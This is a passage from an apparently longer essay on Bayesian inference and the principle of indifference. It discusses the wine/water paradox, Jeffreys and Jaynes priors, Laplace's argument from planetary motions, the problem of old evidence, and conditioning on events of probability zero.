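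Von Kries had used a similar example, which Keynes repeats. Suppose we know only that the specific volume of a substance is between 1 and 3. It is then as likely to be below 2 as above. But the density is the reciprocal of the specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1 and is as likely to be below 2/3 as above. That would make the specific volume as likely to be below 1.5 as above.

The mathematician Richard von Mises introduced the wine and water problem in 1928, using a mixture with at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. He thought a probability had to be a frequency in a long series of similar cases, so for him the problem had no answer until someone specified a series of mixtures. The limits of 1/3 and 3 come from a 2004 paper by Jeffrey Mikkelson, who defended the principle of indifference.

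The same problem can arise with a finite list of possibilities. In another of Keynes's examples, someone who knows nothing about the sizes of countries considers a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. By the same principle, the man is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the first two judgments together imply that he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France.

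Some questions have nearly the same answer whichever scale is chosen. Henri Poincaré showed that on a wheel with many alternating red and black compartments, any smooth prior for where the ball stops gives red and black nearly equal probabilities. Similarly, the probability that the fourth decimal digit of the wine-to-water ratio is even is very close to 1/2 under all three priors. Keynes objected that the argument assumes a smooth numerical prior exists.

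### Fisher's other scale for an unknown chance

In 1922 Fisher used this difficulty to argue against inverse probability. Bayes and Laplace had given equal probability to equal intervals of an unknown chance x. Fisher replied that one could instead measure the chance by an angle φ, where x = sin²φ and φ goes from 0 to 90 degrees as x goes from 0 to 1. (His own angle differs from this one only in its unit and starting point.) Somebody who knows nothing about x also knows nothing about φ, and so has as much reason to make φ uniform as to make x uniform.

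The two choices lead to different predictions. After one success in one trial, the probability of a success on the next is the probability of two successes in two trials divided by the probability of one success in one trial. With x uniform, these are the averages of x² and x, which are 1/3 and 1/2, so the ratio is 2/3. With φ uniform, they are the averages of sin⁴φ and sin²φ, which are 3/8 and 1/2, so the ratio is 3/4.

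In general, a uniform φ replaces Laplace's (s+1)/(n+2) with

(s + 1/2)/(n + 1).

For an unbroken run of sunrises, this nearly doubles the odds on the next one. Laplace's 1,826,214 to 1 becomes 3,652,427 to 1. The difference is negligible for the Paris births, as it usually is in large samples that include many successes and many failures.

Defenders of the uniform prior could appeal to Bayes's scholium, which treats every number of successes as equally likely. A uniform φ fails this condition because it gives zero, one and two successes in two trials probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. But the condition itself needs a defense, as the example of the eight orders of three trials showed.

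The uniform prior remained the standard choice throughout the nineteenth century, and early criticism of Bayesian methods centered on it (Robert, 2014, *Des spécificités de l'approche bayésienne et de ses justifications en statistique inférentielle*).

### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

Keynes tried to save the principle by restricting it. He required that the relevant evidence be symmetrical between the alternatives, and deciding which evidence is relevant takes judgment. A ball's color is usually irrelevant to whether someone will draw it, but it matters if the person uses a magnet and the black balls are iron while the white ones are tin. Keynes also required that the alternatives be indivisible, so that none can be split into possibilities of the same kind. "The British Isles" fails this test if Great Britain and Ireland are also on the list, and the inconsistency disappears if we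 define "country" so that no country contains two others.

Every range of ratios contains smaller ranges, so the restricted principle assigns no probability to the wine-to-water ratio being at most 2. For the same reason, it gives no uniform prior for an unknown chance. Keynes could accept this because he thought many probabilities had no numerical value. His restriction removes the contradiction but doesn't supply the numerical priors required to apply the general form.

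In urn problems, the restriction does give prior probabilities, but with these priors the balls drawn give no information about the rest. Keynes rejected Laplace's equal priors for the possible numbers of black balls, because some numbers can occur in more ways than others, and applied the principle only to the complete colorings. Each ball is then black with probability 1/2 whatever the colors of the others, as in the urn that someone filled by tossing coins.

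He illustrates the consequence with an example from von Kries. Two cards from different packs lie face down, and someone turns over one, which is black. If two black cards, two red cards and one of each were equally probable, the other card would be black with probability 2/3. If each card is independently as likely to be black as red, the probability is 1/2. The second answer is clearly right for two cards from different packs, but the same assumption about an urn that someone filled in an unknown way would mean that 99 black balls in a row, drawn without replacement from 100, are no evidence about the last one.

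### Choosing the natural quantity

Mikkelson argued that the principle gives a single answer if we apply it to the amounts of wine and water, not to ratios calculated from them. Between a quarter and three quarters of the liquid in the glass is wine. If every amount of wine in that range is equally probable, so is every amount of water, and the answer is 5/6.

This has the advantage of treating wine and water alike, but it assumes that the total is fixed while the composition varies, and the problem does not specify how the mixture was made. Suppose a bartender starts with a liter of water and adds between 1/3 of a liter and 3 liters of wine. A uniform prior for the amount of wine added then gives 5/8. If he starts with a liter of wine and adds water, the same reasoning gives 15/16. If he pours a random amount of each, up to a liter, and keeps only mixtures within the limits, the answer is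 7/8. The answers differ even though the glass holds a definite quantity of liquid in every case.

Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, offers several solutions besides Mikkelson's and concludes that a probability has no meaning apart from its sample space, the set of possibilities to which it belongs. This dependence explains why the answers differ, but someone who knows only the limits of the ratio still has to choose a sample space.

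### Jeffreys's invariant prior

Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946, based on the likelihood, that gives the same prior whatever scale we use. If a small change in x would greatly change the probabilities of the possible results, we can learn a lot about x from one trial. The Fisher information I(x) measures how much we can learn. To find it, we take the rate at which the logarithm of the likelihood changes with x, square it, and average over the possible results.

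For a single trial with chance x, a success has likelihood x, and the logarithm of x changes at the rate 1/x. A failure has likelihood 1 − x, whose logarithm changes at the rate −1/(1−x). Weighting the squares by the probabilities of success and failure gives

I(x) = x × 1/x² + (1−x) × 1/(1−x)² = 1/x + 1/(1−x) = 1/[x(1−x)].

Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of the information. The area under that curve from 0 to 1 is π, so the prior density is

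f(x) = 1/[π√(x(1−x))].

The scale makes no difference to the result. Let φ be any other measure of the same chance. The rate of change with respect to φ is the rate with respect to x multiplied by dx/dφ, so the information is multiplied by (dx/dφ)² and, if φ increases with x, its square root is multiplied by dx/dφ. The same factor converts a density for x into a density for φ, so the rule gives every set of hypotheses the same probability on either scale.

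For Fisher's angle, dx/dφ is 2√(x(1−x)), so the information is 4 for every φ, and the prior is uniform in φ. Jeffreys's rule therefore gives the same prior that Fisher had offered as an arbitrary alternative to Bayes's. After one success, the probability of another under this prior is 3/4.

A drawback of Jeffreys's rule is that the prior depends on the planned experiment. Suppose that one person plans a single trial, another plans to continue until the first success, and both succeed on the first trial. The likelihood is x in both cases. But the second plan requires 1/x trials on average, so its information is 1/[x²(1−x)], and Jeffreys's rule gives weights proportional to 1/[x√(1−x)]. These weights have an infinite total until the success is taken into account. The probability of another success is 3/4 for the first person and 2/3 for the second. This conflicts with the likelihood principle,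 under which results with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions about the unknown. Robert discusses this principle as a justification for Bayesian inference.

The rule also requires an observation, and the wine problem does not include one. Jeffreys's prior gives equal probability to intervals that are about equally hard to tell apart in the planned experiment. In an 1892 reply to von Kries, A. Nitsche had already suggested counting the smallest physically distinguishable intervals. Keynes suspected that this would only provide another scale, as conventional as the rest. The mixture supports his suspicion, because different ways of measuring it lead to different priors.

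| Planned measurement | Quantity with a uniform prior | Probability that the ratio is at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one tiny particle at random and see if it is wine | Angle whose sine is the root of the wine fraction | 0.825 |
| Read the fraction of wine with a constant error | Fraction of wine | 0.833 |
| Read the ratio of wine to water with a constant error | Ratio of wine to water | 0.625 |
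| Read the ratio with a constant percentage error | Logarithm of the ratio | 0.815 |

It is strange that our opinion of the contents of a glass should depend on which instrument we are about to use. Robert writes that no prior is the least informative one, and he accepts Jeffreys's prior in a more modest role, as a convention against which people can compare the priors they choose.

### Jaynes's transformation groups

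The American physicist Edwin Jaynes looked for symmetries in the problem itself. He started from the principle that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. So if we can transform a problem into another about which we have exactly the same information, the prior should be the same in both. A transformation group is a set of such changes, and ideally only one prior is unaffected by all of them.

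Jaynes's best example is a problem that Joseph Bertrand posed in 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The answer is 2/3 if the chord's direction from one fixed end is uniformly distributed, 1/2 if its distance from the center is, and 3/4 if its midpoint is uniformly distributed over the circle's area. Jaynes pointed out that the problem does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should not change if the circle is a little larger or a little to the left. Only 1/2 meets this condition. He and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 tosses agreed with the predicted distribution.

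The experiment confirms the solution for straws tossed from a distance. It is less clear that the experiment supports a principle about ignorance, because straws that fall independently of the circle's position have a physical symmetry, as a die does.

In the wine problem, exchanging the words "wine" and "water" leaves our information unchanged, since the limits are the same for both ratios, so the prior must make mostly wine and mostly water equally probable. This rules out the uniform priors on the two ratios, which give 5/8 and 15/16, but the priors that remain can give any answer from 1/2 to 1. We could narrow the range by requiring the same form of prior whether we measure the liquids by volume or by weight. Switching scales multiplies the ratio by a constant, and the only prior of the same form on both scales is uniform in the logarithm of the ratio, which gives 0.815. Mikkelson's uniform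 fraction fails this requirement. If we replaced the wine with a liquid half as dense as water, a uniform fraction by volume would still give 0.83, but a uniform fraction by weight would give 0.78.

We could also require that the prior keep the same form when we top up every possible glass with the same proportion of water. Adding the water multiplies the fraction of wine by a constant. No prior meets both this requirement and the one about weight. Jaynes conceded in 1973 that he did not see how to apply his method to wine and water without ambiguity. He suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no prior can satisfy all the symmetries.

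Jaynes had proposed an argument for an unknown chance in 1968. He imagined a large population in complete confusion about whether a trial will succeed. Everyone receives the same evidence, which multiplies each person's odds by the same number. Jaynes held that the population should be as confused as before, so the distribution of opinions must not change. The only weighting with this property is uniform in the logarithm of the odds, which makes it proportional to 1/[x(1−x)] in terms of the chance x. Its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution.

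After one success the total weight is still infinite, so the rule gives no probability for the next trial. If we approach this weighting through proper priors, the probability of another success approaches 1. But after one success and one failure, the likelihood x(1−x) cancels the weighting and leaves the uniform distribution. Jaynes took this to mean that Laplace's prior is appropriate for someone who already knows that both results are possible. This is an attractive way to reconcile the two priors, but Jaynes's symmetry argument and Jeffreys's rule still give different priors for the same unknown chance.

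### Walley's sets of priors

In work published in the 1990s, the statistician Peter Walley argued that if our information does not determine a single prior, we should apply the general form to every prior in a suitable set and report the lowest and highest results.

For an unknown chance, he used the formula that Carnap and Johnson had studied, with two kinds of outcome. He fixed λ, the weight of the initial opinion, but let the initial probability of success be anything between 0 and 1. After s successes in n trials, the probability of another success then ranges from

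s/(n+λ) to (s+λ)/(n+λ).

Walley suggested a λ of 1 or 2. The uniform prior belongs to the set with λ = 2, and Jeffreys's to the set with λ = 1.

| Successes and trials | Uniform prior | Jeffreys's prior | Walley's range, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 in 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.333 to 1 |
| 10 in 10 | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.833 to 1 |
| 600 in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.599 to 0.601 |

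Unlike a single number, the range shows how much of a prediction comes from the data. It also does not depend on how many categories we sort the outcomes into. After three red balls in three draws, Laplace's rule gave 4/5 with two color categories and 4/6 with three, but Walley's range with λ = 2 is 3/5 to 1 in both cases.

But the evidence does not determine λ, so we still have to choose it. If we admit every λ, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many trials we see, because the set always includes priors that those trials barely change. To learn anything, we therefore have to exclude some priors rather than stay completely noncommittal.

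The probability that the mixture's ratio is at most 2 can be anything from 0 to 1 across all priors between the limits, but ranges from 1/2 to 1 across those that treat wine and water alike. Suppose a ticket pays £24 if the ratio is at most 2. Someone with the second set of priors would buy it for less than £12 but would never sell it for less than £24. At £18 he is not committed to buying or selling, so he needs a further rule if he must choose.

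### The subjective view

De Finetti and other subjectivists reject the idea that ignorance requires any particular prior. A prior expresses a person's opinion, and the only requirement is that the person's probabilities be consistent with one another. On this view, one person can assign probability 5/8 to a ratio of at most 2 and another can assign 15/16 without either being mistaken.

One person cannot hold both opinions, because "wine to water is at most 2" and "water to wine is at least 1/2" are the same event. Suppose he values a ticket that pays £24 if this event occurs at £15 under the first description and at £22.50 under the second. An opponent can buy the ticket from him for £15 and sell it back for £22.50, a sure profit of £7.50. The apparent contradiction in probability theory is therefore an inconsistency in one person's prices, which he can remove by choosing either price or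 a third.

Fisher's objection also no longer applies, since nobody has to derive a prior from ignorance of x or φ. Someone whose opinion is uniform in x has an opinion that is not uniform in φ.

A drawback of this view is that it gives a person with no opinion no way to choose one. It also allows someone to be 99.9% sure, for no reason, that the ratio is above 2. Robert replies that different priors are no more objectionable than different experiments, which lead to different likelihoods. The comparison is only partly convincing, because two investigators can combine independent experiments by multiplying the likelihoods, but the general form includes no rule for combining two people's priors.

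## The motions of the planets: chance, a common cause and unlisted hypotheses

The wine-and-water problem has a complete list of hypotheses, because the ratio must lie somewhere between the limits, and only the priors are in doubt. Laplace also applied inverse probability to the question of why the planets and their satellites all move in the same direction, although nobody could list all the possible answers.

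### Laplace's 43 motions

Seen from the north, the planets circle the sun counterclockwise and in nearly the same plane. As far as Laplace knew, the satellites circled their planets in the same direction, and the sun and planets also rotated that way. In the *Philosophical Essay*, Laplace counts 43 such motions: 11 revolutions of planets, including the four asteroids then known, 18 revolutions of satellites, and 14 rotations, which are those of the sun, six planets, six satellites and the ring of Saturn. He puts the odds at more than four trillion to 1 that this arrangement "is not the result of hazard".

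The *Essay* omits the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose each motion was equally likely to go either way, independently of the others. The first motion sets a direction, and each of the other 42 matches it with probability 1/2. All 43 then agree with probability 1/2⁴², or about 1 in 4.4 trillion.

In the *Analytic Theory*, Laplace gives no total for the motions, but he calculates how improbable it is that the orbits lie so nearly in one plane. In 1801 the angles between the earth's orbit and those of the ten other planets added up to 82.3 degrees, or 0.914 of a right angle. If every angle from 0 to 90 degrees were equally probable for each planet, the probability of a sum no larger than a fraction s of a right angle would be s¹⁰/10!, provided s is at most 1. For two planets, we can treat the angles, measured in right angles, as the coordinates of a point in a unit square.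 The points whose coordinates add up to s or less fill a triangle in one corner, with area s²/2. For ten planets, the corresponding region is a corner of a ten-dimensional unit cube, with volume s¹⁰/10!.

The result is about 1 in 9 million. Laplace multiplies it by 1/2¹⁰, because the ten planets also revolve in the same direction as the earth, and gets about 1 in 9 billion. The figure of 1 in 9 million depends on what we take to be equally probable, as with the wine. If the planes of the orbits were oriented at random in space, small angles would be rarer than large ones, and the probability of a sum this small would be less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

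Laplace ran the same test on the hundred comets recorded up to the end of 1811. Of these, 53 moved in the planets' direction and 47 the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of 47 or fewer moving backward would be about 0.31. The comets' average inclination was 46.6 degrees, close to the 45 expected if all angles were equally probable. Laplace inferred that the planets' motions had a common cause but the comets' did not. He proposed that this cause was a hot solar atmosphere that once reached beyond the outermost planet. In his account, the atmosphere left behind zones of vapor as it cooled and shrank, these zones gathered into planets, and the planets' atmospheres formed satellites in the same way.

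Laplace's count of 43 is too high. It includes six satellites that the astronomer William Herschel had reported around Uranus, of which four do not exist and two have orbits almost perpendicular to the planets' common plane. It also includes the rotations of six satellites that always keep the same face toward their planets, so if they revolve forward they must also rotate forward. Removing these twelve motions leaves 31, one of which is probably the rotation of Venus, which radar showed in the 1960s to be backward. The probability that at least 30 of 31 independent motions agree is 1/2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. This is 131,072 times Laplace's figure, but still very small.

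### Michell's stars and Forbes's criticism

Laplace cites a similar argument about the stars by the English clergyman John Michell. In *An Inquiry into the Probable Parallax, and Magnitude of the Fixed Stars* (1767), Michell asked whether the Pleiades, a small group of bright stars, could have come together in the sky "by mere chance". He took the six brightest and supposed that 1,500 stars at least as bright were scattered at random.

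Michell measured the distances of five of the stars from the sixth, Maia. The nearest, Taygeta, is 11 arcminutes away. A circle of that radius covers so little of the sky that the probability of any of the 1,500 stars falling inside it is about 0.0038. Michell found the corresponding probabilities for the other four distances, multiplied all five together, and allowed for any of the 1,500 stars being the central one. He concluded that the odds against such a group were nearly 500,000 to 1.

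Hughes and Cartwright (2007), in *John Michell, the Pleiades, and Odds of 496,000 to 1*, find a mistake in Michell's multiplication, which ignores the distances among the other five stars. They divide the sky into areas the size of the Pleiades and calculate a probability of 1 in 26 million that six of Michell's 1,500 stars would share one of these areas. But a fixed division of the sky misses groups that straddle a boundary. If a circle of that size can lie anywhere, the probability is 36 times as large, or about 1 in 720,000, which is close to Michell's answer. With a modern count of about 720 stars of this brightness, the probability is about 1 in 58 million.

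Michell's other example, the close pair β Capricorni, is much weaker. He assumed that 230 stars were as bright as these two and found odds of 80 to 1 against their being so close. Hughes and Cartwright point out that one of the two is far fainter, and that thousands of stars are at least as bright as the fainter one. With modern counts, the probability of such a close pair arising by chance is 21%.

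In 1849 the Scottish physicist James Forbes attacked Michell's reasoning. He argued that a small probability of this kind measures how little we should have expected the group before looking at the sky, not how improbable it is that the group, now that we have seen it, arose by chance. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert had made a related objection in 1768. He argued that any particular arrangement of the planets is enormously improbable beforehand, so by the same reasoning we could infer a special cause whatever we saw. Keynes quotes this objection with approval.

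D'Alembert's objection defeats an argument that uses only the probability under chance, but we can answer it by bringing in the rival hypothesis. If the 43 motions had been an irregular mixture of forward and backward ones, that mixture would have had the same probability under chance, 1/2⁴², ignoring which direction we call forward. We could invent a cause that produces exactly this mixture, but there are 2⁴² mixtures and as many such causes. If these causes share a prior equally, each receives only 1/2⁴² of it, which cancels its high likelihood. The actual arrangement is evidence against chance because a single simple cause, with a prior of its own, would make it probable.

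Keynes also objected that Michell's method would give a high probability of a physical connection even if we had seen only one close pair of stars. He thought the real evidence was the large number of close pairs. Herschel had already confirmed Michell's conclusion by observing that the stars in some pairs orbit each other.

### Boole's two missing numbers

*George Boole*, a guide to Boole's writings on probability, records that a letter by Forbes prompted him to write about Michell's problem in 1851. Three years later, Boole stated the general difficulty as a formula. Let p be the probability of the observed arrangement under chance, a the prior probability of a common cause, and c the probability that such a cause would give this arrangement. (Boole's own a is the prior of chance.) If chance and a common cause are the only possibilities, then

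P(chance | arrangement) = (1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + ac].

This is the rule for two hypotheses. Laplace calculated p, but the odds he gave are posterior odds, which also depend on a and c. De Morgan had done the same with the inclinations of the orbits. From a probability of 0.00000012 under chance, he inferred odds of 1 to 0.00000012 for "a necessary cause". Boole showed that the formula gives these odds if a is 1/2 and c is 1, and he saw no justification for either value. Measuring them would require experience of how solar systems form, which he thought we could not get.

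Boole was right that the formula gives no definite posterior without a and c, but weak assumptions about them are enough to conclude that chance is improbable. Chance has a posterior below 1% when ac is more than 99 times (1 − a)p. With Laplace's p, this holds whenever ac is greater than about 2 in 10¹¹, and with the corrected count of motions, whenever ac is greater than about 3 in a million.

| Prior of a common cause, a | Probability it gives the arrangement, c | Posterior of chance, Laplace's count | Posterior of chance, corrected count |
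|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.02% | 97% |
| 1/1,000,000,000 | 1/1,000 | 19% | over 99.99% |

The conclusion fails only if a common cause has an extremely small prior probability or would almost never produce a solar system like ours. Neither is plausible for a physical process such as the cooling of a rotating cloud. For β Capricorni, however, p is about 0.2, so chance remains a serious possibility unless a physical connection has a high prior probability.

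Keynes applied the same reasoning to the argument that a designer must have made the human eye. The eye may be far more probable if a designer exists than if none does, but this can only raise whatever probability the designer's existence had beforehand. A man who finds a watch on a desert island can reasonably infer a watchmaker, because he already knows that watchmakers exist and that one might have visited the island.

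### Causes that nobody has listed

Boole's c combines many different causes, and its value depends on how the prior is divided among them, just as the likelihood of "not urn 1" depended on the priors of urns 2 and 3. In 1749 Buffon proposed that a comet struck the sun and knocked out the material that formed the planets. Laplace objected that this might explain why the planets revolve in one direction, but not why the satellites do or why the bodies rotate in that direction.

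Suppose that a collision guarantees the agreement of the eleven planets and leaves the other 32 motions in Laplace's count to chance. The collision hypothesis then has a likelihood of 1/2³², which is 1,024 times that of chance. If a shrinking atmosphere makes all 43 motions agree, its likelihood is about 4 billion times that of a collision. All three hypotheses could still be false, so the rule's denominator must also include a term for the catch-all hypothesis that none of them is true.

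A catch-all hypothesis has no definite likelihood, because "some other cause" does not tell us what to expect. Let chance have a prior of 0.5, the atmosphere 0.3 and the catch-all 0.2, leaving out the collision. Let the atmosphere have a likelihood of 0.9, and call the likelihood of the catch-all u. The posterior of the atmosphere is

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.2u),

apart from a negligible term for chance. This can be anything from 57%, if u is 1, to almost 100%, if u is 0. The posterior of chance is below 1 in 2 trillion whatever u is. The missing likelihood therefore matters a great deal if we want to know which cause acted, but hardly at all if we want to know whether the motions were due to chance.

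To deal with this difficulty, the American philosopher Abner Shimony recommended in his 1970 essay "Scientific Inference" that we give every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough that evidence could make it probable, and reserve some prior probability for the catch-all. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, we can take its prior out of this reserve. The reserve keeps us from becoming certain of a theory merely because we cannot think of a better one. But we must still guess its size, and we cannot update it by the rule, since the catch-all has no likelihood.

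Wesley Salmon, another American philosopher, proposed in 1990 that we leave out the catch-all and compare only the hypotheses we can state. The odds form allows this, so the motions favor the atmosphere over a collision by a factor of about 4 billion, whatever other causes there may be. Salmon thought that scientists choosing between theories mostly need comparisons like this one.

His proposal avoids the unknown likelihood, but it gives us no reason to believe the winning hypothesis. Suppose an astronomer knows the 43 motions and has thought only of chance and a collision. If she gives them equal priors and treats the list as complete, the collision has a posterior of 99.9%. Then someone suggests the atmosphere, and she gives it a prior of only one in a million. The collision's posterior drops to about 0.01%, although she has observed nothing new. The odds of 1,024 to 1 for the collision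 over chance are still correct, but she should not have relied on the 99.9%, because it assumed that her list was complete.

### Kyle Stanford's unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists are often in this astronomer's position. They repeatedly accepted the best theory they had thought of, and later scientists adopted one that nobody had considered, although the earlier evidence supported it equally well. His main examples are theories of inheritance. Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sends particles to the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because the same hereditary material shaped both. If such failures were common in the past, today's fundamental theories probably also have good rivals that nobody has thought of.

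In terms of the rule, this is an argument that the catch-all often deserves a high posterior. It doesn't follow that every theory is equally likely to be false. Critics reply that there are far more scientists now and that they search more thoroughly. The strength of the argument also depends on how closely today's theories resemble Stanford's examples.

The later history of the planets supports part of his argument. The sun has nearly all the mass of the solar system but very little of its rotational motion, which Laplace's theory of a shrinking solar atmosphere could not easily explain. In the early twentieth century, many astronomers preferred the idea that a passing star had pulled material out of the sun. They later returned to a rotating cloud, but with physical processes that Laplace had not imagined. Assigning a high posterior to Laplace's detailed account in 1820 would therefore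 have been a mistake. But all these theories explain the planets' shared direction by a common cause, so that broader conclusion survived each change.

### Changing the list after the evidence

We can use the rule to change probabilities when we learn which of the listed possibilities are false, but not when the list grows. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when we become aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. They called this principle reverse Bayesianism. In the astronomer's case, the odds between collision and chance would remain 1,024 to 1 after she heard of the atmosphere.

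This works well in that case, but the principle becomes ambiguous when the old possibilities had more than one description. Suppose a person with no evidence yet gives probability 1/2 to chance and 1/2 to a cause, and a collision is the only cause he knows. For him, "a collision" and "some cause" cover the same cases. When he hears of the atmosphere, "some cause" includes it but "a collision" does not.

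| Ratio he keeps | Chance | Collision | Atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to collision | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance to "some cause" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The table assumes that he finds the two causes equally plausible. Each row preserves a ratio he accepted before, but they can't both be right. The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have used cases with this structure to argue against reverse Bayesianism as a general rule. Which ratio he should keep depends on why he chose 1/2, which can't be determined from his old probabilities alone.

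Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) give the catch-all a prior and a likelihood but leave both as unspecified symbols. When a new theory appears, they take its prior from the catch-all's prior, then calculate how probable the theory makes all the evidence collected so far, as if it had been on the list from the beginning. This calculation corrects the astronomer's 99.9%, but it requires her to assign a probability to observations she has already made.

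### Glymour's problem of old evidence

The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun slowly moves around the sun. Other planets cause most of this motion, but astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Newton's theory could not account for about 43 arcseconds of it per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived this unexplained amount from his general theory of relativity, and physicists have regarded the result ever since as strong evidence for the theory.

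In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that the rule cannot explain why. Let H be general relativity and E the 43 arcseconds. In 1915 astronomers were already certain of E, so P(E) was 1. If E is certain, then P(H and E) equals P(H), and therefore

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H).

The evidence leaves the theory exactly as probable as it was before. Evidence that was already nearly certain can raise the probability only slightly. If P(E) is 0.999, E can multiply the probability of H by at most 1/0.999, an increase of about 0.1 percent.

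The same argument applies to Laplace. Astronomers knew how the planets move long before he proposed his atmosphere. Someone certain of these motions gives them probability 1 even on the hypothesis of chance, so the figure 1/2⁴² never enters the formula.

One reply, developed by the British philosopher Colin Howson, is to use the probabilities a person would have if he did not know E. This works well for the likelihoods in Laplace's problem. Independent motions, each equally likely to go in either direction, all go in the same direction with probability 1/2⁴², whether or not anyone has observed them. We used likelihoods this way for the urns, where the onlooker calculated after seeing the white ball.

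The priors are harder to determine. Einstein tested an earlier version of his theory against Mercury in 1913 and got only 18 arcseconds. If he had not known about the discrepancy, he might have had a different opinion of the final theory, or never have arrived at it. It is also unclear what else we must suppose he did not know. If we remove the 43 arcseconds but leave the observations and planetary tables from which they follow, he could work them out again. Defenders of the reply can say that the prior should represent the support from all the other evidence, whatever Einstein would have thought. That avoids speculation about his life, but we still have to decide what counts as other evidence.

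### Learning that a theory explains the evidence

The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that the new information Einstein gained in November 1915 was that general relativity implies the 43 arcseconds. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner would have known this from the start. Garber instead treats "hypothesis H implies evidence E" as a separate statement whose probability can be below 1. He proved that learning this statement can then raise the probability of H even if E is already certain.

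Garber showed that such an increase is possible, but not that it has to happen. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson gave conditions that guarantee it. Let X be the statement that H adequately explains E, and Y the statement that H's best competitor does. Hartmann and Fitelson compare how probable H would be in the four cases where X and Y are each true or false. The numbers here are only illustrative.

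| | The competitor explains E | The competitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| H explains E | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| H does not explain E | 0.1 | 0.3 |

They require that H be more probable when it alone explains E than in either case where H does not explain E, and more probable when both explain E than when only the competitor does. H must also be at least as probable when both explain E as when neither does. Each number in the top row is then at least as large as each number in the bottom row, and at least one is larger, so learning X must raise the probability of H. If the four cases are equally probable, that probability rises from 0.325 to 0.45.

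The proof is correct, but its conditions assume most of what we wanted to explain. Someone who doubts that explaining a known fact can support a theory has no reason to accept them. Garber's approach also doesn't cover people who already know that the theory explains the fact. A physics student today may learn about relativity and Mercury's orbit in the same lecture, and we still think the orbit is evidence for the theory.

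Jan Sprenger (2015) combined the two replies by starting from probabilities that do not take E as known and then asking what learning X adds. As an invented example, suppose that H has a prior of 0.1 and that X has a probability of 1/4 whether or not H is true. If H is true and explains the advance, E is certain. Otherwise the unexplained advance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and the measurements place it within an interval of 2 arcseconds, so E has a probability of 1/50.

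Before anyone has done the derivation, the likelihood of H is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/50 = 0.265. This is 13.25 times the likelihood of not-H, so E raises the probability of H from 0.1 to 0.60. The derivation raises the likelihood ratio to 50 and the probability to 0.85. The rise to 0.60 represents the support from the advance itself, and the further rise to 0.85 represents the effect of what Einstein learned in 1915.

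This version gives a reason for the increase, since the derivation shows that H makes E more probable than we could have known before. But it still requires the hypothetical probabilities that caused trouble for Howson, and the result depends on the rival hypotheses. If the unexplained advance could have been anything up to 1,000 arcseconds, the likelihood ratio after the derivation would be 500 and the probability of H would be 0.98.

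Many scientists are suspicious of old evidence for a different reason, which is that a theorist can design a hypothesis to fit it. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall accounted for Mercury's advance by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to about 2.00000016. With that exponent, the law gives the 43 arcseconds as surely as relativity does. But Hall chose it from a range of values that would have given other advances. If every advance from 0 to 100 arcseconds is equally probable across that range, the law with an unspecified exponent has a likelihood of 1/50. If we instead treat the exponents that fit as a separate hypothesis, its likelihood is 1, but it receives only 1/50 of the law's prior probability. The product of prior and likelihood is the same either way, and it would also be the same if Hall had published the law before anyone measured Mercury's orbit.

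## A great circle on a sphere: evidence of probability zero

The rule gives no answer when the evidence E has probability 0, the opposite extreme from Glymour's problem of old evidence, in which E has probability 1. Conditional probability is defined as P(H and E)/P(E), and if P(E) is 0, P(H and E) is also 0, so the formula yields 0/0.

Evidence of this kind is common in theory, because an exact value of a continuous quantity usually has probability zero. When the true value could be any number between 0 and 1, at most 10 of those numbers can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on. We could therefore put all the numbers with positive probability in a list, but no list can hold every number between 0 and 1, so nearly all of them have probability zero.

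Real instruments round their readings. A thermometer reading of 20.3 degrees means only that the temperature is between 20.25 and 20.35. That range has a positive probability, so the ordinary rule applies. Statisticians treat such readings as exact because it simplifies the mathematics, and they expect finer rounding to lead to the same answer, but on a sphere the answer depends on how we round.

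Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that the ratio of two probabilities does not adequately analyze conditional probability. Easwaran considers the strongest kind of case for this view in *Conditional Probabilities*. If someone picks a point at random on a globe and tells us that it lies on the Greenwich meridian, the probability that it is in the northern hemisphere is surely 1/2, although the ratio is undefined.

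### Two answers for one circle

Suppose the point is uniformly distributed, so that equal areas of the globe have equal probability. We learn that it lies on a certain great circle through both poles. What is the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator?

Every part of the circle looks like every other part. Two arcs of 60 degrees each lie within 30 degrees of the equator. Together they make up 120 of the circle's 360 degrees, so the probability seems to be 1/3.

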